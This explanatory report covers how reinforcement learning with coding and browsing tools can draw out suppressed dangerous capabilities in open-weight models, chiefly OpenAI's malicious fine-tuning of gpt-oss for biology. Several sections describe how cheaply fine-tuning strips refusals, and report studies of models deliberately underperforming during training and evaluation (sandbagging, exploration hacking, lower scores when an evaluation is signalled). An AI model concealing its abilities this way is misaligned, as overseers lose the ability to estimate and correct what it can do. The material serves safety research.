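# Reinforcement learning on coding and web tasks as a way to elicit dangerous capabilities suppressed in a released AI model

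## What does it mean for a released model to have a suppressed capability?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has released its weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Before release, developers usually train such models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon or a computer intrusion. That training works by changing the weights, and anyone who downloads the model can change them again. One strong way to do so is reinforcement learning on tasks in which the model writes code, runs commands or searches the web. Developers use the same kind of training to make ordinary assistants better at their work, so applying it to a released model may make the model more skilled as well as stop it from refusing.

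In 2025, before releasing its open-weight language model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model as a well-funded attacker might and then measured its abilities in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure, called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

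A suppressed capability is something a model can do but does not do by default, either because it refuses or because nobody has elicited it. Elicitation is any effort to get a model to perform at the limit of its ability, whether through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training.

### How a model learns, and how it learns to refuse

Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text using trillions of words and word fragments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It includes refusal training, which teaches the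 model to decline requests its developer considers harmful.

Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, and later trained the model to refuse certain unsafe requests. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning harmful knowledge in the first place. Refusal training changes how the model responds when someone asks for that knowledge, without removing what it has already learned.

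Post-training comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and adjusts the model to produce answers like them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for its paying customers, describes a repeated cycle in which the system draws several responses to each prompt, a grader gives each a number, and the system adjusts the model accordingly. RL therefore requires a way to recognise a correct answer, but nobody has to write one out.

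A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer connects it to tools, which are programs that carry out commands the model writes and return the results as text. For example, a terminal runs code and a browser fetches web pages. An agentic environment is a training or test setting in which the model uses such tools over many steps. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tool responses. In a harmless rollout, a model might read a faulty program, run its tests, see which one fails, edit a line and run the tests again. RL can score the whole rollout by whether the tests pass at the end.

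### Three reasons for a low score

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. A low score has at least three possible explanations. The model may have refused. It may be able to do the task, but the test failed to elicit the ability, perhaps because the tools worked badly or the model stopped too early. Or it may lack the knowledge or skill.

METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a similar distinction in its guidelines on elicitation. It separates "spurious" failures, which a bug fix or a small amount of training would resolve, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. Spurious failures include refusals on ethical grounds and bugs that cut off the task instructions. Real failures include missing expertise in a technical subject and faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. METR recommends that evaluators fix every spurious failure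 or count the run as a success, because anyone who later puts modest effort into the model could fix it too.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a suppressed capability from a missing one. A model that abandons a promising approach after one error may have a bad habit, or it may be unable to tell that the approach was promising. METR puts difficult cases like this in a category called "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task may cause problems on others. It also called its recommendations informed guesses, and had not shown by experiment that the kinds of failure form natural groups.

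As a harmless example, suppose three models are asked to translate a hundred French words into English, and all three score zero. The first was trained to decline every translation request. The second knows the words but answers with long discussions of grammar, which the scoring program marks as wrong. The third saw no French in pretraining. A developer worried about French translation should worry about the first two models despite their scores.

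Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" means that the prompt does not itself supply the skill. In their example of word translation, a reasonable prompt may ask the model to answer as a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might reveal it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that the definition covers what people could exploit by prompting alone, and leaves out capabilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out. Someone who holds the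 weights can fine-tune the model, so for a model released with open weights, "suppressed" should include those capabilities too.

The same ambiguity appears in real test results. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. It also scored zero without hints on simulated computer networks built to test hacking, but Wallace and colleagues report that it never refused on any of their hacking tests. Only the second zero is therefore good evidence about the model's ability.

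The way refusals are counted can greatly change a model's score, even on a test unrelated to weapons. In 2026 the testing company Vals AI ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the model scored about 93% under one way of counting and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure, which moved it from second place to 94th. The gap is not a clean measure of hidden skill, because a separate classifier, a program that screens prompts before they reach the model, blocked the questions, and the higher score includes a weaker model's answers to them. Still, a reader who saw only the 56% would have badly underestimated the system's knowledge of science.

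### What a helpful-only model can settle

To find out what refusals hide, developers make a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply instead of refusing. In the French example, a helpful-only version of the first model would translate, and its score would show how many words it knew. The same training would barely raise the score of the model that rambles about grammar, and would not raise the score of the one that never learned French.

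Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that some of the chemical and biological tests were prone to "refusal-based underperformance", so for several of them it reports scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model. In a case Anthropic had published in July 2026, the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to run an online influence campaign, but the helpful-only version was also well below the ability needed to run one by itself, so removing the refusals would have given an attacker rather little.

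Even a helpful-only model does not always show its full abilities. Anthropic found that its own would occasionally refuse or underperform on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though the company judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. A more troubling possibility is that training against refusals stops a model from refusing openly but leaves it failing to try. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) lists this among the ways a developer could accidentally cause sandbagging, the concealment of a model's true abilities. In that study, one team prepared five models, some trained to underperform on purpose and some harmless decoys, and another team had to tell which were which. In the first phase, the second team read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, and it misclassified four of the five. The underperforming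 models were trained to hide their skill, so the result does not show how often concealment happens by accident. But it is a reason to doubt that a model lacks an ability just because it complied and did badly.

Another way to check is to train the model further. Thinking Machines, an AI company that had recently released open-weight models, noted in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) that adversarial fine-tuning can separate capabilities that are "genuinely absent" from ones that are merely suppressed and easy to bring back. If a skill appears after a little training, the model probably already had it, but if it appears only after long training on new material, the model may have learned it from that training.

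### Who can train a released model further

Anyone with an open-weight model's weights and enough computing power can undo the suppression. The amount needed depends on the aim. Removing refusals can cost very little. For the stronger attack, which uses reinforcement learning (RL) to elicit dangerous capabilities, Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good RL software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an adversary could do substantial further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

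Once a model's weights are released, the developer has few ways to intervene. Casper and colleagues point out that users can switch off any filter packaged with the model, that nobody can monitor its use centrally, and that nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies. In April 2025, after complaints about an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because it ran the model on its own servers. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

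In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies training data or a scoring rule, and the provider trains the model on its own machines. The customer can use the resulting model but never receives the weights. The provider can screen what the customer submits, monitor how people use the model, cut off access or close the service. OpenAI's hosted RL service, for instance, had moderation on by default, according to the forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations for self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 and won't let any customer start a new job after 6 January 2027.

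Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than a service that only answers prompts, but less than publishing the weights, because the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. The company sells such a service, so it has an interest in the argument. The argument seems right, though how much the provider's control reduces misuse depends on whether its screening catches harmful training, and early experience was not encouraging.

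### What the early fine-tuning studies found

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (October 2023) tested Llama-2, whose weights Meta had released, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. A very small amount of supervised fine-tuning largely removed both models' refusals, at a cost of less than a dollar for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The change extended well beyond the training examples. To measure it, the researchers used 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories drawn from the companies' lists of prohibited uses, and had another model rate the answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent.

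Other groups reached the same result at about the same time. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) cited four papers from 2023 as evidence that fine-tuning can undo safety training with very few examples. By 2026, removing safeguards had become common practice. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July of that year the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Thinking Machines now assumes, when making release decisions, that refusal is not a durable safeguard for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues go further, writing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Tamper resistance, meaning how much modification a safeguard withstands before it fails, can therefore only make an attack harder.

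These studies provide only limited evidence about danger. Qi and colleagues measured whether a model complied with harmful instructions, but a model can comply and still give a useless answer. Their models were also weak by present standards. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when a fine-tuned model performs a task its developer had trained it not to perform, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the fine-tuning uncovered the old ability or taught it again.

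### What reinforcement learning with tools adds

RL in an agentic environment makes that problem harder because it can change both a model's willingness and its skill. A model that practises tasks with a terminal may refuse less, use its existing abilities more reliably, and learn to do things it could not do before. With a browser, it can also look up facts that are not in its weights. When gpt-oss's biology scores rose during such training, Wallace and colleagues attributed the rise partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater capability.

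A high score after training is weak evidence that the released model had that much suppressed capability. Comparing the released model with its helpful-only version is more informative, because the difference between their scores is a rough estimate of how much capability refusals concealed. Any further gain from RL on the subject itself combines existing ability that the training elicited with new ability that it taught.

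An attacker has no reason to care whether training removes a model's refusals or adds skill, since either is useful. The difference matters to a developer deciding on a release, because one can be much harder to do than the other. Almost anyone can strip refusals from a downloaded model or find a copy without them. Adding skill may take expert data and a large computing budget, so far fewer people could do it, at least until one of them publishes the result.

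## How can reinforcement learning bring out what a model does not show by default?

Reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens behaviours that a model already produces. If a useful behaviour turns up once in twenty attempts, RL can often make it the model's usual behaviour, but it cannot strengthen one that never turns up.

### One update, step by step

Developers use several versions of RL, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its own internal methods. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used published method, shows the idea with little mathematics. One update has four steps:

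1. The training program gives the model a task and has it make several attempts, say 16. The model picks each word partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
2. A grader scores each rollout. In the simplest scheme, a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0.
3. The program compares each score with the rest of the group and works out a number for each rollout, its advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. The larger the advantage, the larger the push.

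The program then moves on to other tasks and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of updates or more. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the advantage of rollout i as follows, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of rollout i, mean(r) is the average score of the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Subtracting the average gives a rollout credit only if it scores higher than the model's average attempt at the same task. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a success count for more when successes are rare.

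If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If eight of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. A success on the harder task is therefore weighted nearly four times as heavily as one on a task that the model solves half the time.

Every word in a rollout shares the same advantage, so a single update also strengthens any useless steps in a successful one. Over many groups this effect mostly averages out, because useless steps appear about as often in failures as in successes, while helpful steps appear mainly in successes.

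### Why rare successes matter

Suppose a model can multiply three-digit numbers if it writes out its working, but it usually answers straight away and gets it wrong. If each attempt has probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16.

If p is 0.05, about 56% of the groups contain a success for RL to strengthen. The model then writes out its working more often, and p rises. Once p reaches 0.2, about 97% of groups contain a success. Eventually the model writes out its working nearly every time, and somebody who tested it only before and after training might think it had learned to multiply.

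If p is 0.001, only 1.6% of groups contain a success. Training may still start, but slowly. With 1,000 multiplication problems, about 16 groups would contain a correct answer on the first pass. The same habit helps with every problem, so those few successes raise the chance of a correct answer on all the others. Training with a lot of compute can therefore bring out a skill that a few hundred test questions would probably miss.

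If p is zero, all 16 attempts fail. Every score then equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the scores do not change the model. Cai and colleagues call this a zero-advantage group, and point out that it arises on the very problems a model most needs to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that this family of methods cannot make progress if the starting model never generates a correct answer. A developer then has to change something else, for instance by adding easier problems or showing the model some worked solutions.

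### Willingness, reliability and new skill

In the multiplication example, RL might stop a model from refusing to multiply, make it write out its working every time instead of once in twenty, or teach it a workable method it lacked.

Refusal is the easiest of these to change. Wallace and colleagues used a further stage of RL to reduce gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and report that this can preserve its performance on general benchmarks such as a graduate-level science test. Refusals also interfere with the other changes, because a model that declines every attempt at a task never produces a success, however skilled it is.

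It is harder to tell whether training has taught a model a new skill or improved its use of an old one. Some researchers deliberately hide a skill in a model and test whether training recovers it. Others look for problems that a model could never solve before training but can solve afterwards.

### Tests on models with a known hidden skill

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which they trained to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the stronger performance without the password, and compared the result with the score the model got with it, which showed what the model could do. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were coding, competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

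Supervised fine-tuning on good answers worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Demonstrations in one subject usually recovered performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations that were often wrong gave poorer results, no matter how many the researchers used.

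For the RL experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues assumed that somebody could recognise a good answer but nobody could write one. RL recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining faults. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model, with only 1 billion parameters, that was very bad at mathematics, so the locked model seldom produced correct answers. When the researchers started from a model that produced random text, RL made no progress. RL's success depended on how often the locked model succeeded by accident, which closely matches the arithmetic above.

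These tests may have been easier than real cases. The researchers had specifically trained the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. The weak behaviour also imitated the strong behaviour, so RL had some successes to reinforce. In a separate experiment with very small models, skills locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as skills locked later, but all were eventually unlocked.

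*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider comparison on password-locked models, covering prompts with examples, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning. Methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best in that comparison, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

### When a model avoids the successes

The formula also shows how a model could defeat RL. If it never gave a good answer during training, all the answers in each group would score the same, every advantage would be zero, and the skill would stay hidden. In RL, "exploration" means trying varied behaviour. Exploration hacking is when a model deliberately changes what it tries during training to influence the result. Under Jang and colleagues' definition, the model is able to produce the behaviour that training is meant to reinforce but almost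 never does. A developer watching the scores might be unable to tell this from a missing skill.

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model can keep underperforming during RL. They trained models with 14 billion parameters to underperform on certain tasks, then applied RL to recover the skill. On KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, a model that was only instructed to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps, while one trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500.

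Another model passed about 65% of the test cases on ordinary coding tasks, but about 20% when a cue in the task pointed to a safety evaluation. RL barely changed the lower figure. When the training to underperform had been weaker, RL raised scores to two or three times their starting level. Another experiment imitated OpenAI's biology training for gpt-oss, using multiple-choice questions and a simulated search tool. The model improved on ordinary questions and got worse on those marked as an evaluation, although training rewarded correct answers in both cases.

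This is a serious result for anyone who relies on RL alone to estimate a model's worst-case abilities, but the resistance was fragile. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the right answers, so it does not depend on the model to find them. Ten steps restored full performance on the biology questions. On the coding tasks, 80 to 100 steps were enough, using demonstrations from a much smaller model. Models also found it harder to resist RL on tasks with graded scores than on multiple-choice questions, because attempts that pass different numbers of tests earn different rewards, which RL can learn from. A separate AI monitor that saw only the final answers could distinguish models that were underperforming on purpose from weaker models that lacked the ability.

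Jang and colleagues had to train this behaviour in, and they tested only one model family with one implementation of RL. They also looked for signs of it in leading models without this training. When these models were told in a prompt only that they were in RL training, they mostly answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons. When they were also encouraged to think strategically and given a strategy, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

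In another version, the models found the information in files instead. A judge model classed 17.9% of the trials as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23.3% when they contained the most. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models do not explore this way spontaneously. That seems fair if "spontaneously" means without such hints, but 17.9% is not negligible. However, these trials involved no training, so they cannot show whether the models would have continued the behavior long enough to affect the outcome of training.

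### Does RL teach anything new?

Password-locked models have their skill from the start. Researchers disagree about whether RL can also teach a model to do things it could not already do, and the debate relies largely on a measure called pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single task with success chance p, the expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same expression as in the multiplication example. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all.

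Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models matched and then exceeded them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

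Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but also made them lose some of their rarer solutions. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole curve.

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Many of these studies use the American competition AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and argues that on this measure RL does promote sound reasoning.

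The objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for a set of school-level problems that the original model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They saw the same pattern in coding, where passing every test by guessing is almost impossible.

Later studies of how RL changes a model mostly support them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a small model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems RL had raised from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the original model write the answers again, but used the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices for the next word differed. This affected about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

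The 4% figure understates the influence of RL, because a few words can redirect everything after them. Still, the original model wrote the other 96%, so it must have had most of the necessary skill. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar finding for 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after RL. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

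The best evidence on the other side comes from problems that combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained to write simulations of bouncing objects went from almost no success to between 60% and 70% on combinations of features it had not seen in training. It stayed near zero when the motion required a different kind of solution.

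*OMEGA* (2025) found much weaker transfer to combined problems in mathematics, and likewise almost none to problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simple controlled task. RL made the model favor the better of the strategies it had learned in earlier training, and performance levelled off when it had learned only one.

Another possibility is that ordinary RL uses poorly chosen tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025), a controlled study, found real gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were hard but within reach.

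Cai and colleagues tried to move that boundary with a method that picks problems near the limit of a model's ability and adds a few worked solutions from a teacher. In their tests on five models, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a problem 256 times, 226 became solvable. But the total of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so about 38 others went from solved to unsolved. Some of the new ability may also have come from the teacher's solutions, as in distillation.

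On balance, RL seems mainly to make existing skills more reliable. It can also add new abilities by combining those skills, or by starting with problems the model can only just solve and moving on to harder ones. All these experiments used smaller models and shorter training runs than those of the leading developers, so they provide little evidence about the most that RL could teach a large model.

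The gain in reliability may matter more for misuse than the dispute suggests. A person who cannot tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one gets little from a model that is right once in 200 attempts, and much more from one that is right half the time. But where a computer can check the answer, as in many hacking exercises, a patient attacker could run the original model 200 times and keep the attempt that worked. RL would then save the attacker time and money without making much possible that wasn't already.

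### What tools add

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might teach more if models could interact with an environment over many steps, for example through a terminal or a browser. Tools supply outside information and also give feedback during a task. A model that runs a faulty program sees the error message and can try again. If it could only write text, it might never find out about the mistake.

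Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that tools extend the range of solutions a model can reach. They start from an earlier theorem that RL on text alone cannot produce a solution to which the original model gives zero probability. They then consider a task that requires the m-digit binary output of a function with no pattern. A model that can call the function gets the answer, while a model without tools has to guess and succeeds with probability 2^−m, or about one in a million for 20 digits.

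They also make the more practical argument that a program can check ten million cases with a few lines of code, while a model reasoning through them in words would run out of space long before the end.

However, the proof concerns access to tools, which the untrained model gains too. To find out what RL adds, researchers have to give the trained and untrained models the same tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a search tool and a 7-billion-parameter model. Their hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

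With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 out of 100 and the RL-trained model solved 81. With a single attempt, the original model did slightly better, at 36.3% against 33.5%. This reverses the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues take it as evidence that RL with tools expands what a model can do.

The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The RL-trained model gained five questions and lost one, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training had made no difference. On mathematics problems without the tool, it gained three and lost three. Zhai and colleagues also found that RL had mostly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and that much of the change was in how it reasoned about the results.

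Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. A model trained on expert demonstrations for the same 200 problems solved only 73 of the two-search questions and used far fewer distinct search sequences. Nine questions were solvable only by the RL-trained model, and one only by the model trained on demonstrations. Demonstrations can quickly recover a skill that a model already has, as with the password-locked models, but here they narrowed what the model would try.

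Practice with tools could help most on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. A modest gain in reliability, or in the ability to notice and repair a mistake, can therefore make a model look as if it had acquired a new skill. Long tasks are also hard to learn from at first, because early attempts rarely succeed. At 70% per step, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so nearly every group of 16 attempts would contain only failures and give RL no signal.

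How much more RL can bring out also depends on how much RL a model has already had. Most of the mathematics studies began with models fresh from pretraining, which have a lot of room for improvement. gpt-oss had been through extensive RL before its release and had already learned to use a browser. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected targeted gains in the areas they trained for, rather than dramatic changes in its general abilities. The gains in hacking turned out to be small.

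## What did RL with a web browser bring out in biology?

In the biology half of the gpt-oss study, OpenAI tried to make the model as useful as possible to someone planning a biological attack, then gave it written tests. One score rose from zero to more than 70%, mostly because the model stopped refusing. Another rose by about eight points, mostly because the model could use a browser. Scores on two tests of troubleshooting laboratory work barely changed and stayed below experts' scores.

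### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled, well-funded attacker that could also collect specialist data and had a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. They assumed it could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since a group that could do so would not need OpenAI's weights.

The imagined attacker's seven-figure budget could perhaps pay for a training run as large as the one for gpt-oss-120b, but not for the data, failed experiments and specialist staff that come before it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, a common type of AI processor, which would cost about $4.2 million at a rental price of two dollars an hour. The assumption therefore depends on a shortage of expertise at least as much as on a shortage of money.

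OpenAI used its most effective internal RL methods and the software it uses to train its own reasoning models, so outsiders with the same budget would probably do worse. Wallace and colleagues also note that assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

The mention of novices matters because OpenAI uses them to define High capability in biology. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks, a model has that capability if it can give novices meaningful help with creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The person who uses the model need not be the one who trained it. A skilled group could do the training and publish the weights, or a company could raise these abilities by accident while training a model for ordinary science.

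### The training

OpenAI combined two kinds of training. One was compliance training, the further stage of RL that cut gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero. OpenAI makes helpful-only versions of its other models the same way, including ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and carry out tasks.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss with RL on biology tasks, using a web browser, to raise its ability in biology. The model could already browse, but Wallace and colleagues wanted it to browse better because browsing had substantially raised scores on biological risk tests in OpenAI's earlier work.

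The training material included public sets of biology and chemistry questions, OpenAI's own specialist data, general web-research tasks, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. OpenAI added the protocol exercises because the model had fallen furthest short of human experts on that task in early experiments.

### Four tests and their expert baselines

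Gryphon Free Response consists of long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has worked with dangerous biological agents in national security. Another AI model marks the answers against detailed marking schemes. This is the only one of the four tests on which the released model often refused. The questions in the other three are mostly harmless in themselves and serve as proxies for skills an attacker would need.

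The multiple-choice Tacit Knowledge test covers things that people in a field tend to learn from colleagues or their own failed experiments.

ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions. Each one presents a published protocol with a serious error added, describes the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this study, is similar but uses protocols that are not available online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used, then added realistic mistakes, many in hands-on steps that written instructions tend to leave out. OpenAI kept 52 of the protocols.

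Wallace and colleagues charted the scores as they added each kind of training. The percentages below come from a transcription of that chart in a published summary of the paper. The expert scores come from the paper and the model card.

| Test | Original gpt-oss | With compliance training | With browsing as well | With biology training as well | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | about 20 |
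| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 63 (strong individual), 80 (consensus) |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 42 (median), 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 36.4 (strong individual) |

The trained model reached expert level on Tacit Knowledge if the standard is a strong individual expert, but not if it is the experts' combined judgement. The individual score, 63%, is that of an expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than about four-fifths of the group. The consensus score, 80%, is what OpenAI obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. The original model also scored between these two figures before any of this training.

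OpenAI's two documents describe the 54% expert baseline on ProtocolQA differently. Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The model card calls it the consensus score and adds a median of 42%, based on 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The trained model scored 28.2%, far below both figures, so the discrepancy does not change the conclusion.

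On the Gryphon test, the trained model scored more than three times the approximate expert figure. This looks like the most alarming result, but the test can no longer do much to tell more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, because other models also score far above the experts. Three rival open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3 all scored between about 67% and 77% once the researchers had got around their refusals. The test also covers only written answers, and the researchers did not measure whether a novice could use them in a laboratory.

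ProtocolQA had more influence on the safety judgement. In its review of the method, METR (2025) noted that this was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI had been using on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. The released model never refused on ProtocolQA, so refusal training cannot explain its low score. Either the model lacked the ability or the testing failed to elicit it.

A model with a browser might look up the answers during a test. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, ran a classifier over the browsing records to flag possible cheating, and had people review every flagged case. TroubleshootingBench offers some further protection because its protocols are not online. Scores on the two tests were similar, which is mild evidence that lookups did not inflate the ProtocolQA result.

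Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, which they say had similar abilities to the final one, while the model card covers the version that OpenAI released, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable. OpenAI later decided that the estimate also applied to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that it had fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content, because that fine-tuning used no additional biology or cybersecurity data.

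### How much came from compliance, browsing and added skill

Training gpt-oss to comply accounts for 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained on Gryphon Free Response, while browsing added 4.4 and the biology training 4.6. Teaching a model to comply supplies little new biology, so nearly all of those 62.5 points must reflect suppressed knowledge that gpt-oss already had but declined to share.

The model refused few Tacit Knowledge questions to begin with, and compliance training barely changed its score. Browsing raised the score by 8.4 points, while the biology training raised it by only 0.3. The size of the gain from browsing is a little surprising, since the questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field. Perhaps the model found related material online that let it rule out some of the wrong options, which is often enough to answer a multiple-choice question.

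Scores on the two protocol tests changed very little with any of the training. From start to finish, the model gained 1.7 points on ProtocolQA, or about two of 108 questions, and 2.7 points on TroubleshootingBench, or between one and two of the 52 questions that Wallace and colleagues used. Differences this small could easily be chance, and so could the four-point drop on ProtocolQA after compliance training. If RL had taught the model much about debugging protocols, the improvement should have appeared on ProtocolQA, because OpenAI had added training exercises for that skill. But the biology training raised that score by only 2.6 points, or about three questions.

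These shares depend partly on the order in which OpenAI added the pieces. If it had given the browser to a model that still refused, browsing would have added nothing on Gryphon Free Response. The scores also combine the effect of having web access with the effect of having practised using it. An attacker can get access just by connecting a search tool, but the practice requires RL, and the chart does not show how much each contributed.

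Even so, the pattern is fairly clear, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to compliance training and the browser. Training on biology tasks, the part that needs specialist data, added less than five points on every test. People with far less money and skill than the imagined attacker could therefore have achieved most of the same gains.

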